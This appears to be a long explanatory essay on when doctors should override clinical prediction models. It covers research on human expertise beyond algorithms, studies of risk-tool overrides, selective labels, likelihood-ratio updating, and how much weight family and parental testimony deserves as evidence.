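Suppose a model gives 100 patients an 80% risk of a complication and another 100 a 20% risk, and both figures are well calibrated. A doctor examines all 200 and says whether she expects the complication in each. She does this before seeing the scores because inaccurate predictions can mislead clinicians, as *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found. The table gives invented results.

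| Model's estimate | Doctor expects the complication | Patients | Had the complication | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| 80% | No | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 20% | Yes | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 20% | No | 60 | 4 | 7% |

The doctor is right about 140 of the 200 patients, or 70%. If we treat the model's 80% estimate as predicting the complication and its 20% estimate as predicting no complication, the model is right about 160, or 80%. But the doctor can distinguish between patients who get the same estimate from the model. Among those with an estimate of 20%, the actual risk is 40% if she expects the complication and 7% if she does not.

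Whether she should override the model depends on the decision threshold. If treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 50% or more, her opinion should never change the decision, because the actual risk and the model's estimate are on the same side of 50% in every row. She disagrees with the model about 80 patients and is wrong about 50 of them.

The same doctor's "no" can justify overriding the model for one patient but not for another. If treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more, the model recommends it for everyone. The doctor's "no" is then a good reason not to treat the 60 patients in the last row, of whom four (7%) will have the complication, but not a good reason to leave the 40 patients in the second row untreated, because 26 of them (65%) will have it.

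The doctor can't tell from the overall accuracies of 70% and 80% which overrides are worthwhile. She would need records of what she and the model predicted for each patient and what happened. Without them, she might reasonably override the model for a rare and decisive fact, such as the broken leg in Meehl's well-known example, but she would have little basis for overriding it on a general impression.

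### Testing whether doctors know something the model doesn't

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical test for this kind of extra information. They applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit or send home 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel.

A common tool for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23. It uses nine facts: sex, pulse, blood pressure, haemoglobin, blood urea nitrogen, fainting, black stools, heart failure and liver disease. Guidelines classify patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home. The score does not include blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The hospital's records may not show whether a patient takes them either, but a doctor can ask.

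The researchers recorded an adverse outcome if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one. The table compares the doctors' decisions with what would have happened if the hospitals had used the score alone.

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, among those with an adverse outcome | Sent home, among the rest |
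|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit at a score of 2 or more | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit at 3 or more | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit at 8 or more | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting patients who scored 2 or more would have led to roughly 200 fewer admissions than the doctors' decisions, but would have sent home roughly 15 more patients with an adverse outcome. Admitting at 8 or more would have produced the most correct decisions, but would have sent home about 400 patients with an adverse outcome. It ranks first on accuracy only because accuracy counts an unnecessary night in hospital the same as a missed haemorrhage.

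These figures do not show whether the doctors knew anything that the score leaves out. To find out, Alur and colleagues compared patients who were identical on all nine facts:

1. They matched patients into pairs with the same nine values, or the closest available.
2. They counted the doctors' errors, meaning admissions of patients who had no adverse outcome and discharges of patients who did.
3. For each pair, they made a random choice, like a coin toss, about whether to swap the two decisions. If the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, a swap reversed this.
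4. They counted the errors again, and repeated the random swapping 1,000 times.
5. They calculated how often the swapped decisions had fewer errors than the real ones, breaking ties at random. This proportion is the p-value.

If the doctors had used only the nine facts, any further differences between their decisions would be noise, and swapping the decisions for two patients who match on all nine would not increase errors on average. In statistical terms, the decision and the outcome would be independent given the nine facts. If swapping usually increases errors, the doctors must have used something else that helps predict the outcome.

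A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, 44 met both conditions. The doctors had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome in 42 of these pairs and the other patient in two, whereas guessing would have produced a roughly even split (p < 0.001 for the difference). When the researchers used all 1,808 possible pairs, 265 of which did not match exactly, the split was 66 to 4.

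The evidence that the doctors used extra information is strong, but that information made little difference to their accuracy. Randomly swapping their decisions within the 1,808 pairs would add an average of 62 errors among 3,616 patients, raising the error rate by 1.7 percentage points. The increase is small partly because the doctors admitted 86% of patients, so they rarely made different decisions about the two members of a pair.

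The result means only that no algorithm limited to these nine facts could reproduce everything in the doctors' decisions. An algorithm that also had data on blood thinners might. The test does not show what the doctors noticed. It also assumes that their decisions did not affect the outcomes, and here they may have. An urgent procedure in hospital counted as an adverse outcome, and a patient who had gone home could have one only after coming back. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited, because a specialist usually decided on the procedure and readmissions also counted, but it could still explain some of the imbalance between 66 and 4.

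### Finding the patients for whom judgement helps

A hospital that knows doctors add something on average still does not know when to rely on them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They first divided 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups, so that the patients in each group had identical values on the nine facts. Most groups had only a handful of members, so it was impossible to tell in which of them the doctors' judgement helped.

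They solved this by using larger groups. Patients in a group may differ, but no model of a chosen type can usefully distinguish them, so they are called algorithmically indistinguishable. For the bleeding data, they chose simple decision trees, which classify a patient using at most three yes-or-no questions, and got seven groups. Within each group, a regression predicts the outcome from the doctor's decision alone. If the decision carries no information about the outcome in that group, the regression gives it no weight.

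The researchers prove that this procedure improves on every model of the chosen type by at least a certain amount. They measure error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. In each group:

error using the doctor's opinion ≤ error of any such model − 4 × Cov² + 2α

Cov is the covariance between the doctor's opinion and the outcome, which measures how much they vary together. The last term, 2α, allows for models that can still distinguish slightly between patients in the group.

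In the invented example above, the model gave 100 patients a risk of 20%. The doctor expected the complication in 40 of them, and 16 of those 40 had it. The covariance is 0.16 − 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.08, so using her opinion must reduce the error by at least 4 × 0.08², or about 0.026. The error falls from 0.160 to 0.133.

In the bleeding data, the doctors' decisions helped predict outcomes among patients with the same Glasgow-Blatchford score. This was true at most scores, including those just above and below the recommended admission threshold, where extra information is most likely to change which decision is right.

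*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied the same method to detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on chest X-rays. On average, the algorithms were at least as accurate as the human readers. But human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and these patients could be identified in advance. Human judgement also added substantially to predictions on which several algorithms agreed. Agreement between models is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a doctor's doubts, because models that use the same data can make the same mistakes.

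### What happens when professionals override a score

The doctors in the bleeding study were making ordinary admission decisions. Overrides are more selective, because the professional has seen the score and picks out the exceptions. Much of the evidence on actual overrides comes from criminal justice, where assessors use a fixed tool to put an offender in a risk category and can then change the category.

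Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied overrides in the records of 40,539 people in Ontario for *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*. Assessors overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of these overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original levels.

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools for adult and young offenders. Some of the studies separately analysed the offenders whose risk level an assessor had overridden. For these offenders, the tool's original level had a c-statistic of 0.674 and the assessor's had one of 0.593, so the overrides removed nearly half of the tool's advantage over guessing (0.5).

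Some of this fall may be due to the direction of the overrides. If assessors moved everyone they were worried about into the highest category, the c-statistic within that group would be 0.5, even if the group were dangerous. This would still be a loss, because whoever acts on the category could no longer tell these people apart. Assessors may also raise a risk level for reasons other than prediction. They are likely to be blamed more for an offence by someone they rated as low risk than for unnecessary supervision of someone they rated as high risk.

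Professional judgement has done better in a different arrangement, in which the assessor works through a standard list of risk factors and then gives every person an overall rating. In a dissertation, Chevalier (2017) reviewed studies of such ratings. The ratings and the total scores from the same lists predicted about equally well, differing significantly in only 8 of 69 samples. But the ratings added information to the scores, since among people with the same total score, a higher rating went with about twice the odds of the predicted outcome (odds ratio 1.96).

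Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta analyses reveal* reports that a 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues found that structured risk tools outperform unstructured judgement. The structure seems to matter. An assessor who rates everyone against the same list has to consider the same facts each time, while one who overrides a score can act on whatever stands out. This explanation is plausible, but the studies can't confirm it because they did not assign assessors to one arrangement or the other.

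Doctors' overrides could be better than those made in parole offices, because a doctor can order a test to check a suspicion and often learns within days whether it was right. But research on overrides in hospitals has mostly measured how often they happen. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Most of these alerts warn about a prescription rather than estimate a patient's risk, so the figures are only an indirect guide to how doctors treat prediction models.

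A high override rate could mean that the alerts are poor or that tired clinicians dismiss good ones. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) acknowledges that overridden alerts may include useful ones, but still uses published override rates as a rough measure of how many alerts are false. By that measure, its own system, whose alerts were correct 25% to 66% of the time, compares well with existing systems. The comparison is valid only if clinicians were right to dismiss the alerts, which override rates don't measure.

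*Learning from Disagreement* proposes training clinical AI systems on overrides, on the grounds that they show what clinicians prefer. If doctors override as the Ontario assessors did, a system trained this way would reproduce their errors. Before the overrides are used for training, someone has to check them against what happened to the patients.

### Why it is hard to score an override

Checking an override against the outcome is hard because we see only what happened after the doctor's decision, not what would have happened after the other one. Suppose a patient should go home according to her score, but the doctor admits her and she recovers after treatment. She might have recovered at home too. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

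Treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If a model gives a patient a 40% risk of a complication and the doctor treats him, the treatment may prevent the complication. An audit that counted this as a false alarm would make the model look worse than it was, and would make doctors who had ignored similar warnings look wiser.

The opposite problem arises when acting on a prediction makes it come true. Alur and colleagues limit their method to cases where predictions don't influence outcomes, and cite van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) among those who study cases where they do. Withdrawing life support is an extreme case, because a patient who depends on it will usually die without it, whether or not the prediction was right.

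Suppose a model predicts a 90% risk of death for each of 40 unconscious patients, but only 70% of them would die if treatment continued. The model might overestimate the risk because its data came from hospitals that withdrew life support early from similar patients. The doctors follow the model for 30 patients and withdraw life support, and all 30 die. They override it for the other ten, who are no different from the rest, and continue treatment. Seven of these ten die and three survive.

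Of the 40 patients, 37 (92.5%) die, so the model's 90% looks accurate. Auditors would also find that the prediction of death was correct in all 30 cases where the doctors followed it, and that only three of the ten overrides saved a patient, so they might recommend fewer overrides. But about nine of those 30 patients would have survived if the doctors had continued their treatment too. If the developers then updated the model with these 40 records, its estimated risk of death for similar patients would go up.

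The records are accurate, but they cannot include what would have happened to the 30 patients who died if their treatment had continued. Sanders and colleagues similarly note that to test fully what a diagnostic rule adds to judgement, researchers have to assign some patients to judgement alone and others to judgement with the rule, ideally at random. A trial of overrides could compare the outcomes of all patients in units where doctors may depart from the score with those in units where they may not. Nobody would then have to decide which individual overrides were right.

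In the life-support example, none of the 40 patients would survive if doctors always followed the model (an observed death rate of 100%), three would survive if doctors overrode it for ten patients (92.5%), and 12 would survive if doctors continued treatment for everyone (70%). Only a hospital that ignored the model would find out from its own records that the predicted death rate of 90% was too high.

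## How far should evidence about this patient move the estimate?

A hospital can use records of past overrides to find out how often its doctors were right to depart from a score. But a doctor who has just learned something new about a patient has to judge now how much it should change the estimate, and whether that change is large enough to alter the decision.

### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example of a justified override starts with a formula that predicts whether a professor will see a film on Friday night. In Grove and Meehl's version, the formula uses facts such as his age and occupation and puts the chance at 84%. A researcher then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would keep the 84% estimate. Nothing is wrong with the formula, but its developers left out broken legs because they are so rare. A hospital equivalent might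 be a patient whose predicted stay is five days but whose wife, the only person who could look after him at home, died yesterday.

Each such fact is rare, but Grove and Meehl point out that many different rare facts can together affect a sizeable group. If 50 such facts each occur independently in one patient in 500, about one patient in ten has at least one. A ban on overrides would then be wrong for many patients.

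Grove and Meehl were still wary of comparing ordinary overrides to the broken leg, because that case depends on two near certainties. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast stays at home. But a doctor who expects a patient to recover slowly because he lacks motivation may have misjudged his motivation, and may not know how much motivation affects recovery.

### Too many exceptions

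In 1989 the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in *Science* that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. Grove and Meehl later gave an arithmetical argument for this. When a clinician and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and in most comparisons they are not.

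Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this argument. Many disagreements may arise only because the clinician weighed the same facts as the formula, but less well or less consistently. Overrides for real broken legs could then be usually right, yet outnumbered by these other disagreements, and forbidding those overrides would make clinicians' predictions worse. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians should override only for clear-cut exceptions, but they knew of no study that had tested this.

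Some experiments have tested what people do when they can see a formula's answer. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe one in which people had to say which baseball players had won an annual award. The researchers told them that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups got fewer right than they would have by applying it every time. But Dawes and colleagues had few such experiments to draw on, and answering questions about baseball is not much like assessing a patient whom the doctor can examine.

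Dawes also tested exceptions when he was on a university admissions committee. He told his colleagues they would see only applicants with grades and test scores above a cut-off, but he secretly included some below it who had a particular strength that the scores did not reflect. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission, because an applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength in each case.

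A patient counts as an exception only if he differs from other patients with the same score. A family may say, for example, that their father is determined to get home. If most patients with his score are equally determined, the estimate already includes their outcomes, and his determination is no reason to expect him to do better.

### What these studies leave out

The psychiatrist Daniel Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, replies that the studies comparing clinicians with formulas isolated single decisions, with a few fixed options, from the course of care. On a ward, it is often harder to recognise that a decision is needed and to work out the options. Clinicians also want to change what happens to a patient, so they need to know what is causing the illness, which a good prediction may not reveal. Someone also has to notice the broken leg, and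 Luchins argues that knowing which of a patient's many characteristics matter depends on experience that nobody can fully turn into rules.

Recht notes that Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. Recht also argues that when clinicians and statistical rules are judged by average accuracy and the future resembles the past, a statistical rule does better almost by definition, because it is the rule that best fits the average.

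Grove and Meehl had already answered part of this by pointing out that choosing a treatment means predicting that it will make a good outcome more likely, so clinicians who want to change the outcome still depend on predictions. Luchins's argument is a good reason to have an experienced doctor look for exceptions, but it does not show that she will give them the right weight. He himself cites a study in which pathologists' overall ratings of Hodgkin's disease barely correlated with how long patients survived, although a formula combining the same pathologists' separate observations did predict survival.

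He also describes a study of trainee family doctors, who had been admitting 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to coronary care. Researchers gave them a card with a formula based on seven findings. The trainees' decisions became about as accurate as the formula's, even before they had the card and after the researchers took it away. Luchins thinks they had learned which findings to look for. A formula can apparently improve a doctor's judgement even when she does not calculate the score.

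### The updating rule

Probability theory has a rule for adjusting an estimate when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it will not. A 20% risk means odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the outcome will occur, divided by its probability if the outcome will not occur. Suppose that, among patients with an estimated 20% risk of a complication, a sign is present in 60% of those who will have the complication and 20% of those who will not. The ratio is 3, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, so the risk is 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patients, 200 will have the complication, and 120 of them have the sign. Of the other 800, 160 have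 the sign. So 120 of the 280 patients with the sign, or 43%, will have the complication.

Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. In the worked example in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, a positive test result has a ratio of 10.3, which would raise a 20% risk to 72%, and a negative result has a ratio of 0.3, which would lower it to 7%. A broken leg is far stronger evidence. If hip casts are 1,000 times rarer among people who go to the cinema than among those who stay at home, the professor's 84% probability of going falls to about 0.5%.

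The rule also works for a quantity such as length of stay, if we turn the quantity into a yes-or-no question. In the earlier example of a predicted stay of 17 days, half of similar patients needed longer. If a new fact is twice as common among those patients as among the rest, the chance that this patient will need more than 17 days rises from 50% to 67%.

### Counting the same fact twice

*Improving prediction models with new markers* specifies that the likelihood ratio has to be conditional on the predictors already in the model, meaning that it has to come from comparing patients who are alike on those predictors. A ratio from a study that ignored those predictors can be much too large.

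Suppose a model predicts a complication after surgery based only on whether the patient has recently lost weight. A nurse notices that a patient is also eating very little. The table gives invented results for 5,100 earlier patients.

| Lost weight (in the model) | Eating little (not in the model) | Had the complication | Did not | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 120 | 320 | 27% |
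| Yes | No | 80 | 480 | 14% |
| No | Yes | 15 | 400 | 4% |
| No | No | 85 | 3,600 | 2% |

The model gives every patient who has lost weight a risk of 20%, because 200 of the 1,000 such patients in the table had the complication. Across the whole table, 45% of patients with the complication were eating little, compared with 15% of the others. A study of appetite alone would give a ratio of 3, and a doctor who applied it to the 20% estimate would get 43%. But among the patients who had lost weight, the figures are 60% and 40%, so the correct ratio is 1.5 and the risk is 27%. The ratio of 3 is too high because people who eat little tend to have lost weight, which the model already takes into account.

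The overlap is harder to see when a model uses hospital records, which partly reflect what doctors were already thinking. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's c-statistic was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment, the c-statistic fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. The problem depends on the model, since in a similar test of an updated version, the c-statistic fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

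A doctor who suspects sepsis, orders a blood test and then sees the model's score rise may take the higher score as independent support for her suspicion. If the model uses the test order as a predictor, part of the increase comes from that suspicion. If she then raises the estimate further because she is worried, she counts the same suspicion twice.

A gut feeling can overlap with a model in the same way. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covers 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections, assessed by 518 clinicians in English general practices. Clinicians were more likely to feel that something was wrong when parents reported severe symptoms or when the child was wheezing or breathing fast. When they had this feeling, they prescribed more antibiotics and made more referrals. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the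 feeling did not predict which children would come back with signs of getting worse. The extra treatment may have prevented some of those visits, but a doctor's gut feeling will probably add little to a model that already uses the child's symptoms and breathing rate.

### Why frequent overriding fails

Even a doctor who is good at spotting exceptions can be wrong in most of her overrides. Suppose a model's recommendation is right for 980 of 1,000 patients. The other 20 are exceptions, for whom a fact outside the model makes the opposite decision right. A doctor overrides the model for 80% of the exceptions and 10% of the other patients. She makes 16 correct overrides and 98 wrong ones, so only 14% of her overrides are right.

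The doctor flags 80% of true exceptions and 10% of other patients, so her flag is fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 8. But only 2% of patients are exceptions, so by the updating rule, her flag raises the probability that a patient is one to only 14%. The table compares her with a doctor who never overrides and one who overrides only when the case is clear.

| Policy | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrong decisions among 1,000 patients |
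|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Spot 80% of exceptions, wrongly flag 10% of the rest | 114 | 16 | 102 |
| Spot 50% of exceptions, wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest | 15 | 10 | 15 |

The more cautious doctor misses half of the exceptions and still makes the fewest wrong decisions, which supports Grove and Meehl's advice to override only in clear cases. But the result depends on how common exceptions are. If there were 200 exceptions, the doctor who spots 80% would make 240 overrides, 160 of them correct. She would make 120 wrong decisions (80 wrong overrides and 40 missed exceptions), compared with 200 if she always followed the model. Frequent overriding may therefore make sense where a model fits the local patients badly.

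Whether overriding is worthwhile also depends on how serious each error is. With 20 exceptions, the first doctor's overrides prevent 16 errors and cause 98, so they are worthwhile only if missing an exception does more than about six times as much harm as a wrong override. In one study, acting on gut feeling when a child did not seem seriously ill could have caught two of six missed cases, but with 44 false alarms (reported in *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors...*). Having 22 false alarms for each seriously ill child caught may be acceptable if a false alarm means a second examination the next morning, but this is less clear if it means a night in hospital. Another study, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, found that gut feeling had limited value for predicting serious bacterial infection, so it may not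 always be this useful.

### Five checks before an override

Suppose the patient in the appetite example is in a hospital that moves surgical patients to a high-dependency unit, with closer monitoring, at a predicted risk of 30%. He has lost weight, so the model gives him 20%, and the nurse has seen that he is eating little. His doctor can check whether to override the model in this order:

1. Is the fact already in the model? She should look at the list of predictors, and at whether the model uses orders, tests or notes that reflect her own concerns. If the fact is fully included, she can stop here. In this case it is partly included, because the model uses weight loss.
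2. Is the fact reliable? An unreliable report is weaker evidence than the fact itself. Suppose a sign has a ratio of 3 because it is present in 60% of patients who will have the complication and 20% of the rest. If the person reporting it is right only 80% of the time, the report has a ratio of 1.75, and a 20% risk rises to about 30% instead of 43%.
3. Which way does the fact point, and how strongly? She has to consider patients who stayed well as well as those who did not. Among patients who had lost weight, 60% of those with the complication were eating little, which sounds alarming, but so were 40% of those without it.
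4. Does the new estimate cross the decision threshold? Here it rises to 27%, so the recommendation stays the same. If she had counted the weight loss twice, she would have got 43% and moved him.
5. What would each error cost for this patient? A 30% threshold implies that missing a complication is about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary move (0.70 / 0.30). She should adjust the threshold only if the costs are different for him. He might become confused in a strange room, for example, which would be a reason to set it higher.

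The fifth check can change the decision even when the evidence is weak. At 27%, he is close enough to the threshold that she might choose something in between, such as checking on him more often overnight, and review the estimate in the morning.

### Evidence and preferences

This patient may have his own threshold, like the man in the earlier prostate biopsy example. If he says he would accept a move to avoid even a 25% risk of the complication, the doctor should move him. His risk is still 27%, but it is now above the threshold for moving him.

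Families often mix preferences with evidence about the risk. "He was walking two miles a day until last week" is evidence about how well a man may recover. "He would never want to be on a ventilator" is a preference, and doesn't make him more or less likely to survive on one. "He hates hospitals" could mean that he would accept more risk to be at home, which is a preference, or that he is likely to leave before his treatment is finished, which is evidence. The doctor should ask which the family means, because treating a preference as evidence would make his prognosis look worse than it is.

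### When no likelihood ratio is known

For most facts about a patient, nobody has published a likelihood ratio that takes the model's predictors into account. The doctor can still work out how strong the evidence would have to be to change the decision:

ratio needed = odds at the threshold / model's odds

Going from 20% to 30% means raising the odds from 0.25 to 0.43, which takes a likelihood ratio of at least about 1.7. She can then ask whether, among patients with the same score, those who will have the complication are at least 1.7 times as likely to show this sign as those who will not. A QRISK3 score of 9.2% needs a ratio of only 1.1 to reach the 10% threshold for statins, so almost any relevant fact is enough, while a score of 3% needs a ratio of 3.6.

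Published studies often contain figures that she can convert. If a study gives a sign's sensitivity (the share of people with the outcome who have the sign) and specificity (the share of people without the outcome who do not have it), the ratio when the sign is present is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Many studies report an odds ratio instead, and multiplying the model's odds by that would usually exaggerate the effect. *Improving estimation of Parkinson's disease risk* gives a formula for the conversion:

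likelihood ratio = OR / ((1 − p) + p × OR)

Here OR is the odds ratio and p is the proportion of people who have the factor. If the odds ratio is 4 and 20% of people have the factor, the likelihood ratio is 2.5. A 20% risk then becomes 38%, whereas multiplying the odds by 4 would give 50%. The first check still applies to a converted figure, because the study may not have adjusted for the model's predictors.

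If no study covers the sign, the doctor can imagine ten patients with this score who will have the outcome and ten who won't, and guess how many in each group would show the sign. Her guesses will be rough, so she should try both a low and a high value for the ratio between the groups. If both values leave the estimate on the same side of the threshold, the exact ratio doesn't matter. If they don't, she should look for better evidence, such as a test or a second examination. If there isn't time for that, she has reason to follow the model because true exceptions are rare, unless missing one would be much worse than a wrong override.

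A plausible fact can turn out to have a ratio close to 1. When researchers added known genetic variants to the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, its accuracy did not improve (*Incorporating Known Genetic Variants Does Not Improve the Accuracy of PSA Testing*).

### What an override record should contain

A hospital can find out whether its doctors' overrides are justified only if the doctors record enough information when they override. The table lists what an auditor would need.

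| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model's version, estimate and recommendation | A later version may give the same patient a different score |
| The doctor's own estimate, as a percentage | "Higher risk" is too vague to check against outcomes |
| The fact behind the override, and who reported it | Auditors can test a reason that comes up repeatedly, and look for double counting |
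| Whether the reason was risk, preference or something practical | Only an override based on risk tests the doctor's prediction |
| The decision, and any treatment that followed | Treatment can prevent the predicted outcome |
| The outcome to look for, and the date to check it | Nobody can choose a convenient outcome afterwards |

The doctor should record everything except the later treatment before anyone knows the outcome. Dawes and colleagues note that clinicians often get no systematic feedback on their predictions, and that in hindsight people tend to believe they knew the result all along.

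*Learning from Disagreement* shows why the reason for an override matters, using the example of software that recommends a drug for a patient with heart failure. If 35 of 50 family doctors override it because they are unsure how to manage the drug, a system that learned from the overrides alone would rate the drug a poor choice. A doctor who is paid for each visit may also refer the patient to a specialist because it costs her nothing. Acceptances can be just as misleading, since one doctor in the example accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them.

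The hospital also needs records of the patients for whom doctors followed the model. In the 1,000-patient example, records of the overrides alone would show that 16 of 114 were right, but not that the doctor had missed four exceptions. One doctor also rarely makes enough overrides to judge how often she is right. If seven of her ten overrides were right, the 95% confidence interval for her success rate would run from about 40% to 89%. Grouping overrides by reason across the hospital would give larger samples. Grove and Meehl thought that a clerk could keep such a tally, and that a few hundred cases would show how well a prediction system was working.

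If doctors repeatedly prove right to override a model because of the same fact, its developers can add that fact to the model. Dawes and colleagues recommend this over leaving clinicians to adjust each prediction. They cite a 1989 study in which a critical care doctor who had examined the patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, an intensive care score. Its successor, APACHE-III, then did better than doctors' judgement at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. Once a fact is in the model, doctors should stop adjusting the score for it, or they will count it twice.

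## What is a family's testimony worth as evidence?

Relatives often know facts that a model lacks. A doctor who meets an 84-year-old woman for the first time can't tell whether her confusion is new, but her daughter can. The daughter may also say that her mother is a fighter, which is harder to use as evidence. A doctor who gives this remark the same weight as her account of the confusion may overlook a new symptom or be misled by the daughter's optimism.

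### Four kinds of testimony

Family testimony is what relatives or carers report about a patient. It falls into four kinds, which differ in what they can change and in how easily a doctor can check them.

| Kind | Example | What it can change | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed change from the patient's usual state | "She is never this drowsy" | The estimate of whether she is ill or getting worse | Examine her, or ask someone else who knows her |
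| Facts about home and support | "His bedroom is upstairs and I work nights" | The estimate of how long he will need care | Ask for details, or send a therapist to look |
| Opinions about prognosis | "He'll pull through" | Little, unless a fact lies behind it | Ask what the opinion is based on |
| Reports of the patient's wishes | "She wouldn't want a ventilator" | The decision threshold, but not the risk | Ask her, or look for a written statement |

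The changes a family has seen in the patient deserve the most weight as evidence about risk, because relatives can compare her with her usual self and hospital staff usually can't. Saron, Carter and colleagues (2022) interviewed 36 parents of children at a Liverpool hospital for *Parents' experiences and perceptions*, including 19 whose child became critically unwell there. The parents described signs such as grunting, the chest sucking in, and the loss of a child's usual cheekiness.

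However, some of the parents were watching the monitors, and one knew from the doctors' faces that a child was getting worse. A doctor who treats that parent's worry as independent support for her own is counting her own worry twice. If she has time for only one question, "What have you noticed?" is therefore better than "Are you worried?"

### Asking parents whether their child is getting worse

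Monash Health, a hospital group in Melbourne, tested the simpler question on a large scale. From November 2020 to December 2022, its staff asked the adult accompanying each child, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" They were supposed to ask it before every set of vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate and so on) taken after the first assessment. Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the results in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*

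Staff recorded at least one answer in 24,239 of 73,845 eligible emergency presentations, according to *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal of the study by the children's medicine website Don't Forget the Bubbles. Only 4.7% of the nearly 190,000 answers expressed concern. That is a share of answers, though Mills and colleagues describe it as under 5% of caregivers. Staff asked most families several times, and 4,721 caregivers (19.5%) expressed concern at least once.

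| Outcome | Caregiver worried at least once | Caregiver never worried | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 6.9% | 1.8% | 1.72 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.85 |
| Death | 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.02 |

The odds ratios adjust for facts such as age, urgency on arrival and abnormal vital signs. Without adjustment, the odds ratio for intensive care was 4.04, so facts staff already had explain much of the association. The death percentages correspond to only about nine deaths, too few to show whether worry predicted them.

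Mills and colleagues report that, after adjustment, parents' concern was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign. Monash University's press release, *a parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to beat*, says only that the association was as strong. Both compare concern with individual vital signs, such as a fast heart rate, so neither establishes that a parent's worry predicts better than a warning score that combines them.

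Among 1,898 cases with both concern and abnormal vital signs, concern came first in 19%, by a median of 7.3 hours.

### How much of the association is real

Two-thirds of the presentations had no recorded answer. If nurses were more likely to ask when a child looked ill or a parent looked anxious, the results may not hold for children in general.

The number of times staff asked could also matter. Suppose each answer had a 4.7% chance of being yes, whatever the child's condition. A parent asked three times would have a 13% chance of saying yes at least once, and a parent asked 20 times would have a 62% chance. Sicker children have more checks and longer stays, so their parents would appear more worried even if their answers were random. The adjustments that Don't Forget the Bubbles lists include neither the number of times staff asked nor long-term illness, which could make a parent more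 worried and a child more likely to need intensive care.

Staff also knew the parents' answers, and a parent's worry about deterioration set off the hospital's escalation procedure. Doctors decide who goes to intensive care, so a parent's worry may have led to some of the admissions it appears to predict. It may also have led to earlier treatment that kept other children out of intensive care, which would make worry look less informative than it was. Doctors have less discretion over ventilation, and worry's adjusted association with ventilation was about as strong, which suggests that staff reactions don't fully explain the link.

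If we take the figures at face value, we can convert them into likelihood ratios for the updating rule. The unadjusted percentages give a ratio of about 2.6 for a parent who is worried at least once. The adjusted odds ratio gives about 1.5, which is the better figure for a model that already uses vital signs and urgency. If such a model puts a child's risk of needing intensive care at 2%, a parent's worry raises the estimate to about 3%. The unadjusted ratio would raise it to 5%.

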